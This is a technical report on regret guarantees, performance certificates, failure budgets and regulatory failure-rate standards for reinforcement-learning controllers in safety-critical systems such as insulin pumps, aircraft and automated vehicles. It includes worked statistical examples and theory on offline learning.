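# Regret guarantees before deploying learning controllers in safety-critical physical systems

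## Regret, failure cost and the case for a bound before deployment

A learning controller uses a rule learned from data to choose physical actions, such as setting the dose in an insulin pump or moving the joints of a robot arm. Engineers usually build these controllers with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions earn the most reward. On its first day of use, a new controller has no track record, unlike the one already in service, so a bad action can injure someone before anyone has had a chance to learn from it. Some researchers conclude that nobody should deploy a learning controller in such a setting without first bounding its regret, roughly the gap between its performance and the best achievable.

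### An insulin doser

In type 1 diabetes, the body has lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too large an injection causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), and too small a one leaves blood sugar too high, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to an algorithm, which instructs a pump. Most commercial systems use simple control algorithms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control in People with Type 1 Diabetes* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tested learned algorithms instead, but only on simulated patients.

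Their controller acts every three minutes. Its input is nine glucose readings spread over the past four hours, with estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate are still active in the body. The policy is the rule that maps this input to an action, here the dose of basal insulin, the slow background supply. The reward after each action is the negative of a clinical risk score, and it penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Because every ordinary reward was negative, a policy could have improved its total reward by ending the simulation early. Emerson and colleagues therefore had to add a penalty of 100,000 for glucose outside the range that a living body can have.

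The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, for instance, a reward 100 steps away (five hours for this pump) counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy π earns different returns on different days because meals and bodies vary. Its value, J(π), is its expected return.

Offline data are a log of past states, actions and outcomes that the learner cannot add to. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the log. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) proposes training on records from a commercial closed-loop system, so the behaviour policy is that system's algorithm. The behaviour policy is often also the baseline policy, the one currently in use, which any replacement has to beat.

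Coverage is how well the log represents the states the new policy would meet and the actions it would choose. If the old algorithm never gave a large dose at night, the log contains no evidence about large doses at night, however many years it spans. Steier (2026) treats adequate coverage as a precondition for learning from logs in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability. If the log contains nothing like what the new policy would do, no amount of such data can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.

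### Regret and two quantities with similar names

Write π* for the policy with the highest value in the true environment and π̂ for the policy that someone deploys. Then

Regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

Suppose that for one patient the best possible doser has value J(π*) = −40, the newly learned doser has value J(π̂) = −55, and the algorithm now in the pump has value −60. The new doser's regret is 15, but it still improves on the current algorithm by 5. Nobody can measure either figure directly, because each run yields only one realised return, a noisy sample of J(π̂), and computing J(π*) exactly would require full knowledge of the patient's metabolism.

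For a controller that keeps learning while it acts, cumulative regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(πₖ) over rounds k = 1, 2, …, K, where πₖ is the policy in round k. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning bounds this sum. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a bound is little use to the person being treated, because it does not show in which rounds the policy was close to optimal. If each round is a patient, a cumulative bound of 500 over 1,000 patients limits the average regret to 0.5 per patient, but it also allows ten patients to have a regret of 50 each and does not identify them.

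Steier calls regret an average-case metric and argues that it is the wrong one for clinical trials and autonomous vehicles, where the controller has to be good from the outset. This objection applies to cumulative regret. Steier instead wants a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value lies within ε of the optimum, which is also a regret bound, but for one fixed policy.

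Bayes regret is a policy's average regret across possible environments, weighted by the probability the analyst assigns to each. Here, the environments are the ways the patient's body might work. Say the analyst gives 95% probability to an ordinary metabolism, in which the doser's regret would be 1, and 5% to an unusually sensitive one, in which it would be 100. The Bayes regret is 5.95. The actual patient's regret is either 1 or 100, so a policy with low Bayes regret can still do very badly for a patient whose metabolism the analyst thought improbable. The average is also unreliable if the analyst's probabilities are wrong.

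### Theorem, certificate, estimate

Three sorts of result appear in this literature under the heading of performance guarantees, and they license quite different decisions.

A theorem about rates describes how regret shrinks as data accumulate. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault et al., 2026) proves one for a broad class of learned models. Once the number N of logged transitions is large enough, expected regret is at most a constant divided by √N, so four times the data halves the bound. But the constant depends on the unknown environment, and the proof does not specify how large N must be, so a hospital with 90 days of pump logs cannot use the theorem to calculate a numerical bound. The paper describes bounds of this type as primarily characterisations of rates, with limited use for judging whether a particular dataset suffices.

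A regret certificate is a numerical bound, ε, computed for a specific dataset and policy. Under stated assumptions, the regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Dann and colleagues propose that a learning algorithm should issue two certificates before every run: an interval that contains the policy's expected return and an upper bound on its regret. A certificate can also bound performance alone. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), on the control of buses with flexible routes, computes a lower bound on a policy's performance from operating records and compares it with a baseline, which gives the operator a yes-or-no answer on deployment.

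In most of this work, the probability in a certificate refers to chance in the data collection. A procedure that issues 95% certificates, applied to many such datasets, would give a false bound for at most one in twenty of them. People easily misread this as meaning that 95% of nights will pass safely. A certificate on expected return also does not limit the spread of outcomes around the expectation. Dann and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that certificates on quantities such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of runs, may be preferable for high-stakes uses.

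An estimate is a prediction of performance without such a bound, however accurate it has been in tests. Off-policy evaluation, which predicts a policy's return from data that another policy produced, can yield either an estimate or a certificate, depending on the method. The main result of Emerson and colleagues is an estimate from 30 virtual patients. Learning from logs raised the time spent in the healthy glucose range to 65.3%, from 61.6% with the strongest existing method, with no rise in low-glucose events. That is a decent reason to plan a trial, but it doesn't bound what would happen in a real patient, and, as they note, almost all such simulators leave out exercise, stress and illness. An estimate may well be closer to the truth than a certificate, but it comes without a stated probability of being wrong.

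### The argument

The first premise is that trial and error is harmful here. Emerson and colleagues cite two earlier controllers that learned by interaction and needed 7,000 simulated days (more than 19 years) and 1,530 simulated days (more than 4 years) to develop personalised policies. They write that letting an algorithm control a patient's glucose for that long with no guarantee of safety would be unethical. Dann and colleagues observe that performance during this kind of learning can drop sharply whenever the learner starts to explore something new. The premise seems hard to dispute for insulin, but it is weaker where mistakes do little harm or an operator can undo them.

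The second premise is that learning from a log instead does not remove the danger, because the resulting policy may fail on first use. Many methods fit a function that predicts the future return of each action in each state, and the policy picks the action with the highest prediction. For actions that are rare or absent in the log, the predictions are extrapolations, some too high and some too low, and picking the maximum favours the ones that are too high. A learner that can act would try the overrated dose and correct the prediction from the result, whereas a learner with a fixed log cannot. Some methods try to counter this by keeping the policy close to the logged actions, and Emerson and colleagues got their good results with three of them.

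Tuning is a less obvious source of failure. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) note in *SOReL and TOReL*, the preprint of the 2026 article, that methods presented as offline usually have settings which researchers tune by repeatedly running the policy in the real environment, watching it fail and adjusting. This uses computer time in a benchmark, but with a patient it is the trial and error that the first premise rules out.

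These two premises are supposed to imply that someone must know the policy's performance before it acts. The 2025 preprint states this most strongly, for settings where failure endangers human life: "without a reliable regret bound, we cannot deploy agents into the real world". The 2026 journal version has almost the same sentence, but requires a "reliable performance estimate" instead of a regret bound.

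In the revision, the authors call for an estimate of performance instead of a bound on regret. In 2025 they already had a formula that bounds regret, but judged it too conservative for most applications because it guards against the worst environment the controller could meet. Their method, SOReL, approximated regret instead, and in the journal version it predicts the policy's return. The new wording therefore describes SOReL more accurately, but it also sets a lower standard for deployment, and the authors give no new argument that an estimate is enough where lives are at stake.

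The journal version also lowers the standard inconsistently. It still says performance guarantees are needed before deployment, and adds that agents in hazardous settings must have "near-optimal expected returns". An estimate of J(π̂) alone cannot establish near-optimality, which depends on the gap to J(π*) and so also requires some information about the best policy.

A policy may fail on first use, which is a reason to want some assurance beforehand. But even if the premises are true, they don't establish that the assurance must concern regret, or that it must come from analyzing the policy rather than from safeguards around it.

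### Whether the best policy is the right yardstick

Regret measures how much reward a controller loses compared with the best policy. Low regret does not show that patients will avoid hypoglycaemia or do better than on their existing treatment. Even a policy with zero regret is best only according to the reward its designers chose, and if that reward undervalues a harm, the policy can still cause it.

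One remedy is to count the harm separately. A failure cost is a number for the harm done in a run, such as the minutes spent below 70 mg/dl, and a cost budget is the most of it that the operator will allow. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a learning algorithm around such a constraint. Write C(π) for the expected failure cost of a policy and π₀ for the initial policy. The algorithm has to satisfy

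Pr[C(π̂) − C(π₀) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

so that, with high probability, the new policy brings no more low blood sugar than the old one. If the data cannot support that assurance, the algorithm returns no new policy at all.

In 200 trials of a mealtime insulin calculator in a metabolic simulator, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never returned such a policy, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

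The experiment directly supports checking policies before deployment. It doesn't quite show that reward is the wrong measure, because in the bad cases Thomas and colleagues report, the standard algorithm's policies did worse on the reward too. The algorithm had relied too heavily on its estimates of return, and checking a valid bound on the return might have ruled out the same policies. The case for a separate failure cost rests more on situations, which they also describe, where increasing the reward also increases harm.

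The other remedy is to measure against present care. The two comparisons are linked by simple arithmetic:

J(π̂) − J(baseline) = Regret(baseline) − Regret(π̂).

With the invented numbers from earlier, the baseline's regret is 20. A certificate that the new doser's regret is at most 15 would guarantee an improvement, but a certificate of at most 25 would not, even though the doser might be excellent. In practice nobody knows the baseline's regret, so a regret bound alone doesn't show whether the patient would do better with the new doser.

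A comparison with the baseline is also easier to certify. The log comes from the baseline or something close to it, so we can estimate the baseline's value more or less directly from the records, while the best policy may involve actions nobody has tried. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in risk-sensitive settings, only policies that already meet some safety or performance requirement get to collect data, which suggests that the baseline is a respectable floor. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) combine the two remedies by requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each objective separately, and they apply the method to treating sepsis with fluids and blood-pressure drugs. However, according to *More for Less* (2023), leading methods for improving safely on a behaviour policy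 still need a great many samples before their guarantees become practical.

A defender of regret can reply that the concept can account for these concerns. If the best policy is defined as the best among those that stay within the cost budget, regret measures how much benefit the deployed policy misses, even when it harms no one. This is useful because a patient on a mediocre but harmless doser is still losing something, and "no worse than now" is a poor standard where present care is bad. The reply justifies keeping regret as one measure among several, but not treating a regret bound as the guarantee to require before deployment. Steier's version of the demand looks better founded. It requires a policy learned from hospital records to have a certificate, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

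### Whether safeguards could replace the bound

Perhaps nobody needs to know how good the policy is, as long as something stops it from doing damage. A nurse could watch the pump, or engineers could add a shield, a component that blocks any proposed action judged too dangerous. An insulin pump's shield might block any dose that would raise the active insulin in the body above a limit. On this view, proving a bound takes a lot of work to solve a problem that a simple interlock already solves.

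The objection is weaker when it relies on supervision alone. A controller that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day. No nurse will review each one, so the nurse needs a signal for when to step in. The glucose trace is one such signal, but it arrives after the dose. Dann and colleagues designed their certificates for this use. The algorithm outputs its certified quality before it acts, and a human takes over if the figure is too low. This kind of supervision depends on a certificate, so it can't replace one.

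Shields are a more serious alternative. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Safe policy improvement guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy outperforms a baseline assumed to be safe. A shield guarantees that each permitted action is safe relative to a model of the hazards. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, an insulin doser with a perfect overdose shield can still give too little insulin for weeks without any single dose triggering the shield.

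Because the shield's guarantee is relative to a model, it also depends on how engineers know the hazard. The shield may need no data if they know the hazard exactly, as with the reach of a robot arm inside a cage. If they must learn the hazard from the same log as the policy, gaps in the log's coverage affect the shield too. Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from the dataset and knowledge of which states are unsafe, so they claim safety with high probability, not certainty. In their experiments, adding the shield to policy improvement raised both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce, which is evidence for using the two together.

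The objection is still partly right, because if a shield confines the controller to outcomes that everyone can tolerate, high regret means poor service rather than injury. An estimate of performance may then be enough before switching the controller on. The shield would still need a bound, and its builders would have to state how often it will let a dangerous action through.

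## How acceptable regret and failure rates are set

The builder of a shield must decide how often it may let a dangerous action through, and whoever approves a learning controller must set a similar limit for the controller itself. The limit can be an absolute failure rate, a margin against present practice, a cost budget or a ceiling on regret. Official rules for industrial machinery, aircraft, medical devices and automated vehicles rely on failure rates, comparisons with present practice or a regulator's judgement. None of the rules described here limits regret. Researchers propose regret limits but mostly leave the number to whoever uses their method.

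### Failure rates per hour

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant in an emergency or stopping a train automatically. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own range of failure probabilities. Rausand's university lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, give the ranges as follows.

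| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (function in frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failing when needed (function needed at most once a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 11 years of continuous operation, and 10⁻⁸ means one in about 11,000 years.

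The tolerable risk comes from a source outside these ranges, such as the owner's policy or a national regulator. Engineers estimate the risk without protection, and the safety function must reduce it to the tolerable level. Suppose a plant would overheat dangerously once in 10 years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one such accident in 20,000 years. The shutdown function must then cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3.

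The hourly column would apply to a shield on an insulin pump, because the shield would have to act far more than once a year. If 100,000 patients wore the pump all the time, they would accumulate 876 million hours of use a year. The upper limit of SIL 3 would allow about 88 dangerous failures in that time, and the upper limit of SIL 4 about nine. A dangerous failure here leaves the shield unable to work, but does not necessarily injure a patient. Even so, a rate per hour is hard to judge without knowing how many devices are in use.

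The second edition of the standard, from 2010, is still current. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) is the draft third edition of its first part. Voting closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. The new scope mentions artificial intelligence for the first time, as a clarification, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The new edition therefore seems unlikely to give learned controllers their own failure rate.

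The best-known limits on failure rates come from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough. The worse a failure's effects, the rarer it has to be. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may have a probability on the order of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁵ for a failure that could injure passengers, 10⁻⁷ for one that could kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

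The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates the British aviation authority made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Checking the total directly proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its limit, would have a total rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the intended ceiling.

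The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because the aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the design method as a whole, but not for the number by itself. The FAA warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. The agency also says that the values are not its targets for accident rates.

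### Why a learned policy fits these figures badly

The hourly figures suit parts that fail by chance. Rausand distinguishes random hardware failures, such as those from ageing or stress, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a mistake in the specification or the software. Only changing the design or how people make or use the system removes a systematic failure. The FAA similarly offers its probabilities only for hazards it calls "statistically controllable". For design errors in systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of checking the requirements and the design, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

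A learned doser that gives too much insulin after an unusual meal has a systematic failure. Every copy of the policy would give the same overdose in the same circumstances, so installing a second copy as a backup would not prevent it. The overdose still has a probability, but it depends on how often patients eat such meals rather than on component wear. That probability could change if doctors prescribed the pump to a different group of patients.

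Requiring a learned policy to meet a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies a target from component reliability to a kind of error that aviation controls in another way. The target may still be sensible for some controllers, but it needs its own justification.

### Medical devices and the regulator's judgement

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, does not set an acceptable failure rate. Its current edition, from 2019, treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The manufacturer must write down its own criteria for acceptable risk and then show that the device meets them. One concern is that the company selling the device also sets the criteria for it, although regulators can reject its reasoning. But a single rate could hardly suit both a thermometer and a pacemaker, and a seriously ill patient may reasonably accept a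 risk that a healthy one would refuse.

US rules for insulin-dosing software leave the regulator to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the special controls, or conditions for sale, for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump. The agency first wrote them in 2019, in response to a request from the manufacturer Tandem about its Control-IQ system. The maker must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use, and must show that the software keeps treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump. The maker must also trace every identified hazard to a control that it has tested in the final design.

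None of these conditions sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum time in the healthy glucose range. Performance must be "appropriate, as determined by FDA". The label must report how often severe hypoglycaemia occurred in the clinical study, but the rule doesn't set a maximum frequency. If the FDA thinks it necessary, the maker must keep collecting data after sale to look for rare adverse events that a clinical study may well be too small to reveal.

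The requirements for the sensor that feeds the same doser are much more specific. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For readings below 70 mg/dl, more than 85% must fall within 15 mg/dl of the laboratory value, and more than 98% within 40 mg/dl. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dl, more than 70% must fall within 15% of the laboratory value, and more than 99% within 40%. These thresholds apply to the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound, so a good average in a small study isn't enough. Some errors may not occur in the study at all, such as a sensor reading below 70 mg/dl when the true value is above 180 mg/dl.

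In this report's terms, the accuracy standard for glucose sensors requires a certificate for the actual device that patients will wear. Even so, a sensor that barely passes could be wrong by more than 40 mg/dl on nearly one in fifty of its low readings, so an insulin-dosing controller has to handle errors of that size.

The FDA does not explain why it set numerical requirements for the sensor but not for the doser. A likely reason is that a laboratory can measure the true glucose level for each reading, but nobody can determine the ideal dose for each three-minute interval. A regret limit would have the same problem.

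The EU's AI Act also sets no acceptable failure rate. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

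### Margins against present practice

Comparing a new controller with what people use today avoids the need for an absolute standard, but someone still has to decide how much worse the new one may be. Medical trials do this with a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss of benefit, which the sponsor fixes before the trial. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the loss lies entirely below that margin.

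Suppose an existing pump keeps patients in the healthy glucose range 70% of the time, and the margin is 5 percentage points. In a trial, a new pump does 1 point worse, with a 95% interval running from 2 points better to 4 points worse. The new pump passes because even the worst value in the interval is within the margin. If a smaller trial had found the same 1-point loss but with an interval reaching 7 points worse, the pump would have failed. Uncertainty therefore counts against the sponsor, as it does with a certificate.

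A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. According to the FDA's 2016 guidance on these trials, the margin can't exceed the existing treatment's benefit over a placebo, as shown in earlier trials, because otherwise a useless treatment could pass. Doctors and statisticians then usually choose a smaller margin by judging how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. Sponsors propose the margin, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

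Applying the margin repeatedly can also lower standards over time. If each new pump may be 2 points worse than the one before it, five successive replacements could lose 10 points without any failing its trial. A margin of zero, which the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues used for low blood sugar, prevents this in principle. But a new policy exactly as safe as the old one will usually fail such a test, because random variation in the data makes it impossible to rule out a tiny increase in risk.

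In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a rule for automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The January draft of a related global regulation includes the phrase "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

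The word "careful" matters because national crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that matched the average could still be less safe than a careful driver. But no country keeps a separate crash record for careful drivers, so manufacturers will have to construct this benchmark from models or selected data. The draft doesn't set a single number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the draft instead relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers can therefore use whichever evidence suits their system, and the authorities that assess the argument have a good deal of discretion.

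### Turning a regret limit into a failure rate

A regret limit is measured in units of reward, which mean little outside the project that defined them. In the form Steier favours, the user chooses both the permitted regret ε and the probability δ that the guarantee is wrong. SOReL, the method of Fellows and colleagues, also uses a regret threshold. To judge whether an ε of 0.1 is strict or lax, one has to translate it into something a patient or regulator would recognise, such as the probability of a serious failure.

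The translation works if the designers put a price on failure. Let p(π) be the probability that policy π causes a failure during a run, and let each failure subtract L from the return. Let g(π) be the expected return from everything else, and suppose that g differs by at most U between any two policies. Then

J(π) = g(π) − L·p(π).

If the regret of the deployed policy π̂ is at most ε, then

g(π*) − L·p(π*) − g(π̂) + L·p(π̂) ≤ ε.

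Rearranging gives

p(π̂) − p(π*) ≤ (ε + g(π̂) − g(π*)) / L ≤ (ε + U) / L.

U accounts for the possibility that the deployed policy outperforms the best policy in every respect except failures, but loses that advantage by failing more often. With U = 1 and ε = 0.1, L must be at least 1.1 million to keep the excess failure probability at or below one in a million.

The same inequality holds if the best policy, π*, is replaced by the safest policy available, because π* has at least as high a value as any other policy. The bound can therefore be useful even though π* might itself fail often. If some policy never fails, perhaps because it hands control to a person, the deployed policy's total failure probability is at most (ε + U)/L.

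The size of ε hardly matters here, since reducing the permitted regret from 0.1 to zero would lower the required L only from 1.1 million to 1 million. Almost all the protection comes from L, the penalty assigned to failure, so a very small reported regret is little evidence of safety unless L is also known.

Emerson and colleagues' penalty of 100,000 for impossible glucose levels is a real example of an L, although they chose it for another purpose. If ordinary returns in such a simulator varied by 100 and the permitted regret were 10, even this large penalty would only limit the excess failures to 110/100,000, or about one run in 900, a rate no regulator would accept.

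The conversion can mislead if it ignores run length, discounting or the certificate's confidence level. The bound is per run, so one failure in a million day-long runs is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and meeting the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would need an L of about 46 million. Discounting is a bigger problem. With γ = 0.99 and an action every three minutes, a failure at the end of the first day counts for only 0.8% as much as one at the start, so the designers would have to leave failures undiscounted or make L about 125 times as large. If the regret bound comes from a certificate with δ = 0.05, there is also up to a 5% chance that the one-in-a-million limit is false.

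### The statistical price of a large penalty

A large L makes the regret bound itself much harder to obtain. Consider the easiest possible case, in which someone can run the policy n times and average the returns. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of quantities with a known range, says that with probability at least 1 − δ the average overstates the true value by no more than

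(U + L) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If failures carried no penalty and returns ranged over 1 unit, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 with δ = 0.05 would take about 150 runs. With a penalty L of 1.1 million, the same accuracy takes about 180 trillion runs. The number of runs grows with the square of the range, so a penalty ten times as large requires about a hundred times as many runs.

Using the variance of the returns as well as their range gives a sharper bound, known as Bernstein's inequality. If failures happened once in a million runs and the analyst knew the variance, this bound would require roughly 750 million runs, which is far fewer than the range alone requires but still impractical for a hospital. By contrast, about three million runs without a failure would support the one-in-a-million claim directly at 95% confidence.

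These calculations cover only the deployed policy, and a regret bound also needs a limit on the best policy's value. Specialised theorems can use known structure in the problem, so the exact numbers will differ. But anyone who mainly wants a failure rate seems to have little reason to derive it from a regret bound.

### A separate budget for harm

The single scale is also open to an ethical objection, because a large enough gain in ordinary performance can outweigh failures. Suppose L = 1.1 million. Policy A never fails and scores 0.5 on ordinary performance. Policy B scores 0.9 but fails three times in ten million runs, which lowers its value by 0.33 to 0.57. B therefore ranks higher, and A has a regret of at least 0.07 because it trades ordinary performance for safety. If a failure means a death and ordinary performance means slightly steadier glucose, many people would reject that ranking.

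The usual reply is to set a cost budget. The designers look for the policy with the highest J(π) among those that satisfy

C(π) ≤ d,

where J now leaves out the penalty, C is the expected failure cost and d is the budget. With C as the failure probability and d at one in ten million, B is ruled out however well it performs. The separation also helps with the statistics. A bound on ordinary performance depends only on the range U, so it no longer suffers from the huge penalty, although showing that a rare failure is within budget still takes a great deal of data.

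Setting a budget still means trading injury against performance. Someone has to choose d, and a stricter budget may exclude policies that would have helped patients more. Anyone who chooses one in ten million over one in a million accepts that loss in return for fewer failures, even if they never state how much benefit they would give up to prevent one. But the budget puts the choice in terms that patients and regulators can debate, and it stops a designer from quietly accepting more risk in exchange for better performance.

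When failure rates are below the limit, a budget can be less protective than a penalty. Suppose the limit, d, is one in a million, and a third policy, C, scores 0.91 with nine failures in ten million runs. Under the budget, C beats B because it performs slightly better, although it fails three times as often. With the penalty included, C's value is −0.08 and B scores much higher. A designer could combine the two, so that failures within the budget still count against a policy.

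It also matters whether the budget applies to each run or to the average. An average limit of 10 minutes of low blood sugar a night would allow one patient in fifty to spend more than eight hours a night in that state if the others had none. A limit for each patient prevents this but is harder to certify because there is less data on each person.

In research papers, the experimenters usually set the budget, often to make a benchmark suitably difficult. For a real device, the manufacturer and the regulator would set it, and the aviation rules suggest how they might combine a budget with something closer to regret. Besides meeting the numerical limits, an aircraft maker must eliminate significant latent failures, meaning serious faults that can stay hidden, "to the extent practical". EU law similarly requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the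 balance of benefit and risk. Like regret, both requirements compare a design with the best its makers could have achieved, but they cover only harm and don't require makers to quantify the shortfall.

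## Theorems on learning from a fixed dataset

Anyone who sets a limit on regret must still check whether a particular policy meets it. If the policy may not act before approval, the main evidence is a log from another policy. Theorists have worked out how a learner should use such a log and roughly how many records it needs to nearly match the best policy. Their results explain much about why offline learning fails, but they depend on facts about the best policy that nobody knows before deployment.

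### Why rare actions look good

Suppose a clinic has records of two starting doses for the same kind of patient and scores every outcome between 0 and 1. Dose A appears 400 times, with an average score of 0.71. Dose B appears four times, with an average of 0.90. The true expected scores, unknown to the clinic, are 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. A learner that picks the dose with the higher average will choose B, with a regret of 0.20.

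Keeping the highest of many noisy averages makes such mistakes common. If 20 rarely used doses each have a 50% chance of success and appear four times in the log, then in about 72% of such logs at least one of them will have succeeded all four times. The learner will prefer that dose to one that appears 400 times with a 70% success rate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation. A course of action unrelated to the best policy has high rewards in the log by chance.

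Overestimation is worse in sequences of decisions, because most methods value an action partly by the highest-scored action available afterwards. An overrated dose at midnight therefore also raises the scores of the evening doses that lead up to it.

### Pessimism

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each action by a lower bound on its value instead of by the estimate. For the two doses, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.074 for A and 0.74 for B, and with probability at least 95%, both true values lie within these margins of their estimates. The lower bounds are 0.71 − 0.074 = 0.636 for A and 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16 for B, so the learner chooses A.

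The proof that this works takes one line. Write μ(a) for the true value of a dose, m(a) for its average in the log and w(a) for its margin. Let â be the dose with the highest lower bound and a* the dose that is really best. If the margins hold, then

μ(â) ≥ m(â) − w(â) ≥ m(a*) − w(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2w(a*).

The first step holds because a true value is never below its lower bound. The second holds because the learner picked the dose with the highest lower bound, and the third because the average for a* is at most one margin below its true value. So the regret is at most 2w(a*), twice the margin of the best dose. Here the bound is 0.148, and the large margin for B does not affect it.

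If B had been the best dose, the same bound would have been 1.48, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale. The learner would still have chosen A instead of B. Pessimism keeps a learner from choosing an action on little evidence, but it does not help the learner find a good action that rarely appears in the log.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions. Let ι(s, a) be the amount by which the learner's score for action a in state s falls short of what it should be, given the learner's own scores for the next step. If the learner always takes its top-scored action, then

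regret ≤ (sum of ι along the best policy's path) − (sum of ι along the learned policy's path),

where both sums are expectations. An ordinary learner drifts towards states where ι is negative, because those are the states it overrates, and the second sum then adds to the regret. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty large enough that ι is never negative, so the second sum can only help. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives what remains for discounted returns: the 2021 paper bounds the regret by twice the expected discounted sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

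A better learning algorithm cannot remove that remainder. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can beat the pessimistic one by more than factors of the number of features and the length of the run. They assume very little about the log's coverage, but they do assume that the next state and reward depend only on the recorded state and action, and that this dependence stays the same after deployment. The assumption fails if, for example, a patient skipped a dose because she was about to exercise and the log doesn't record the exercise. A longer log with the same omission would not fix this.

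### Measuring coverage

To turn this into a sample size, theorists need a number for how well the log covers the best policy. The usual choice is the concentrability coefficient,

C = max over s and a of d*(s, a) / dᵇ(s, a),

where d*(s, a) is the share of time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and dᵇ(s, a) is the share of the log with that state and action. If the best insulin doser would make a certain bedtime correction in 2% of its steps, and the correction appears in 0.2% of the log, the ratio is 10. C is the largest such ratio. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the log has the same mix of states and actions as the best policy.

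The log needs to cover only the best policy, whereas older theorems needed a bounded ratio for every possible policy, which almost no real log could satisfy. But C is still infinite if the log lacks a single correction that the best policy uses once in a million steps. The penalty bound is less sensitive to such gaps. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, that missing correction would add only about 0.02 to the bound on regret.

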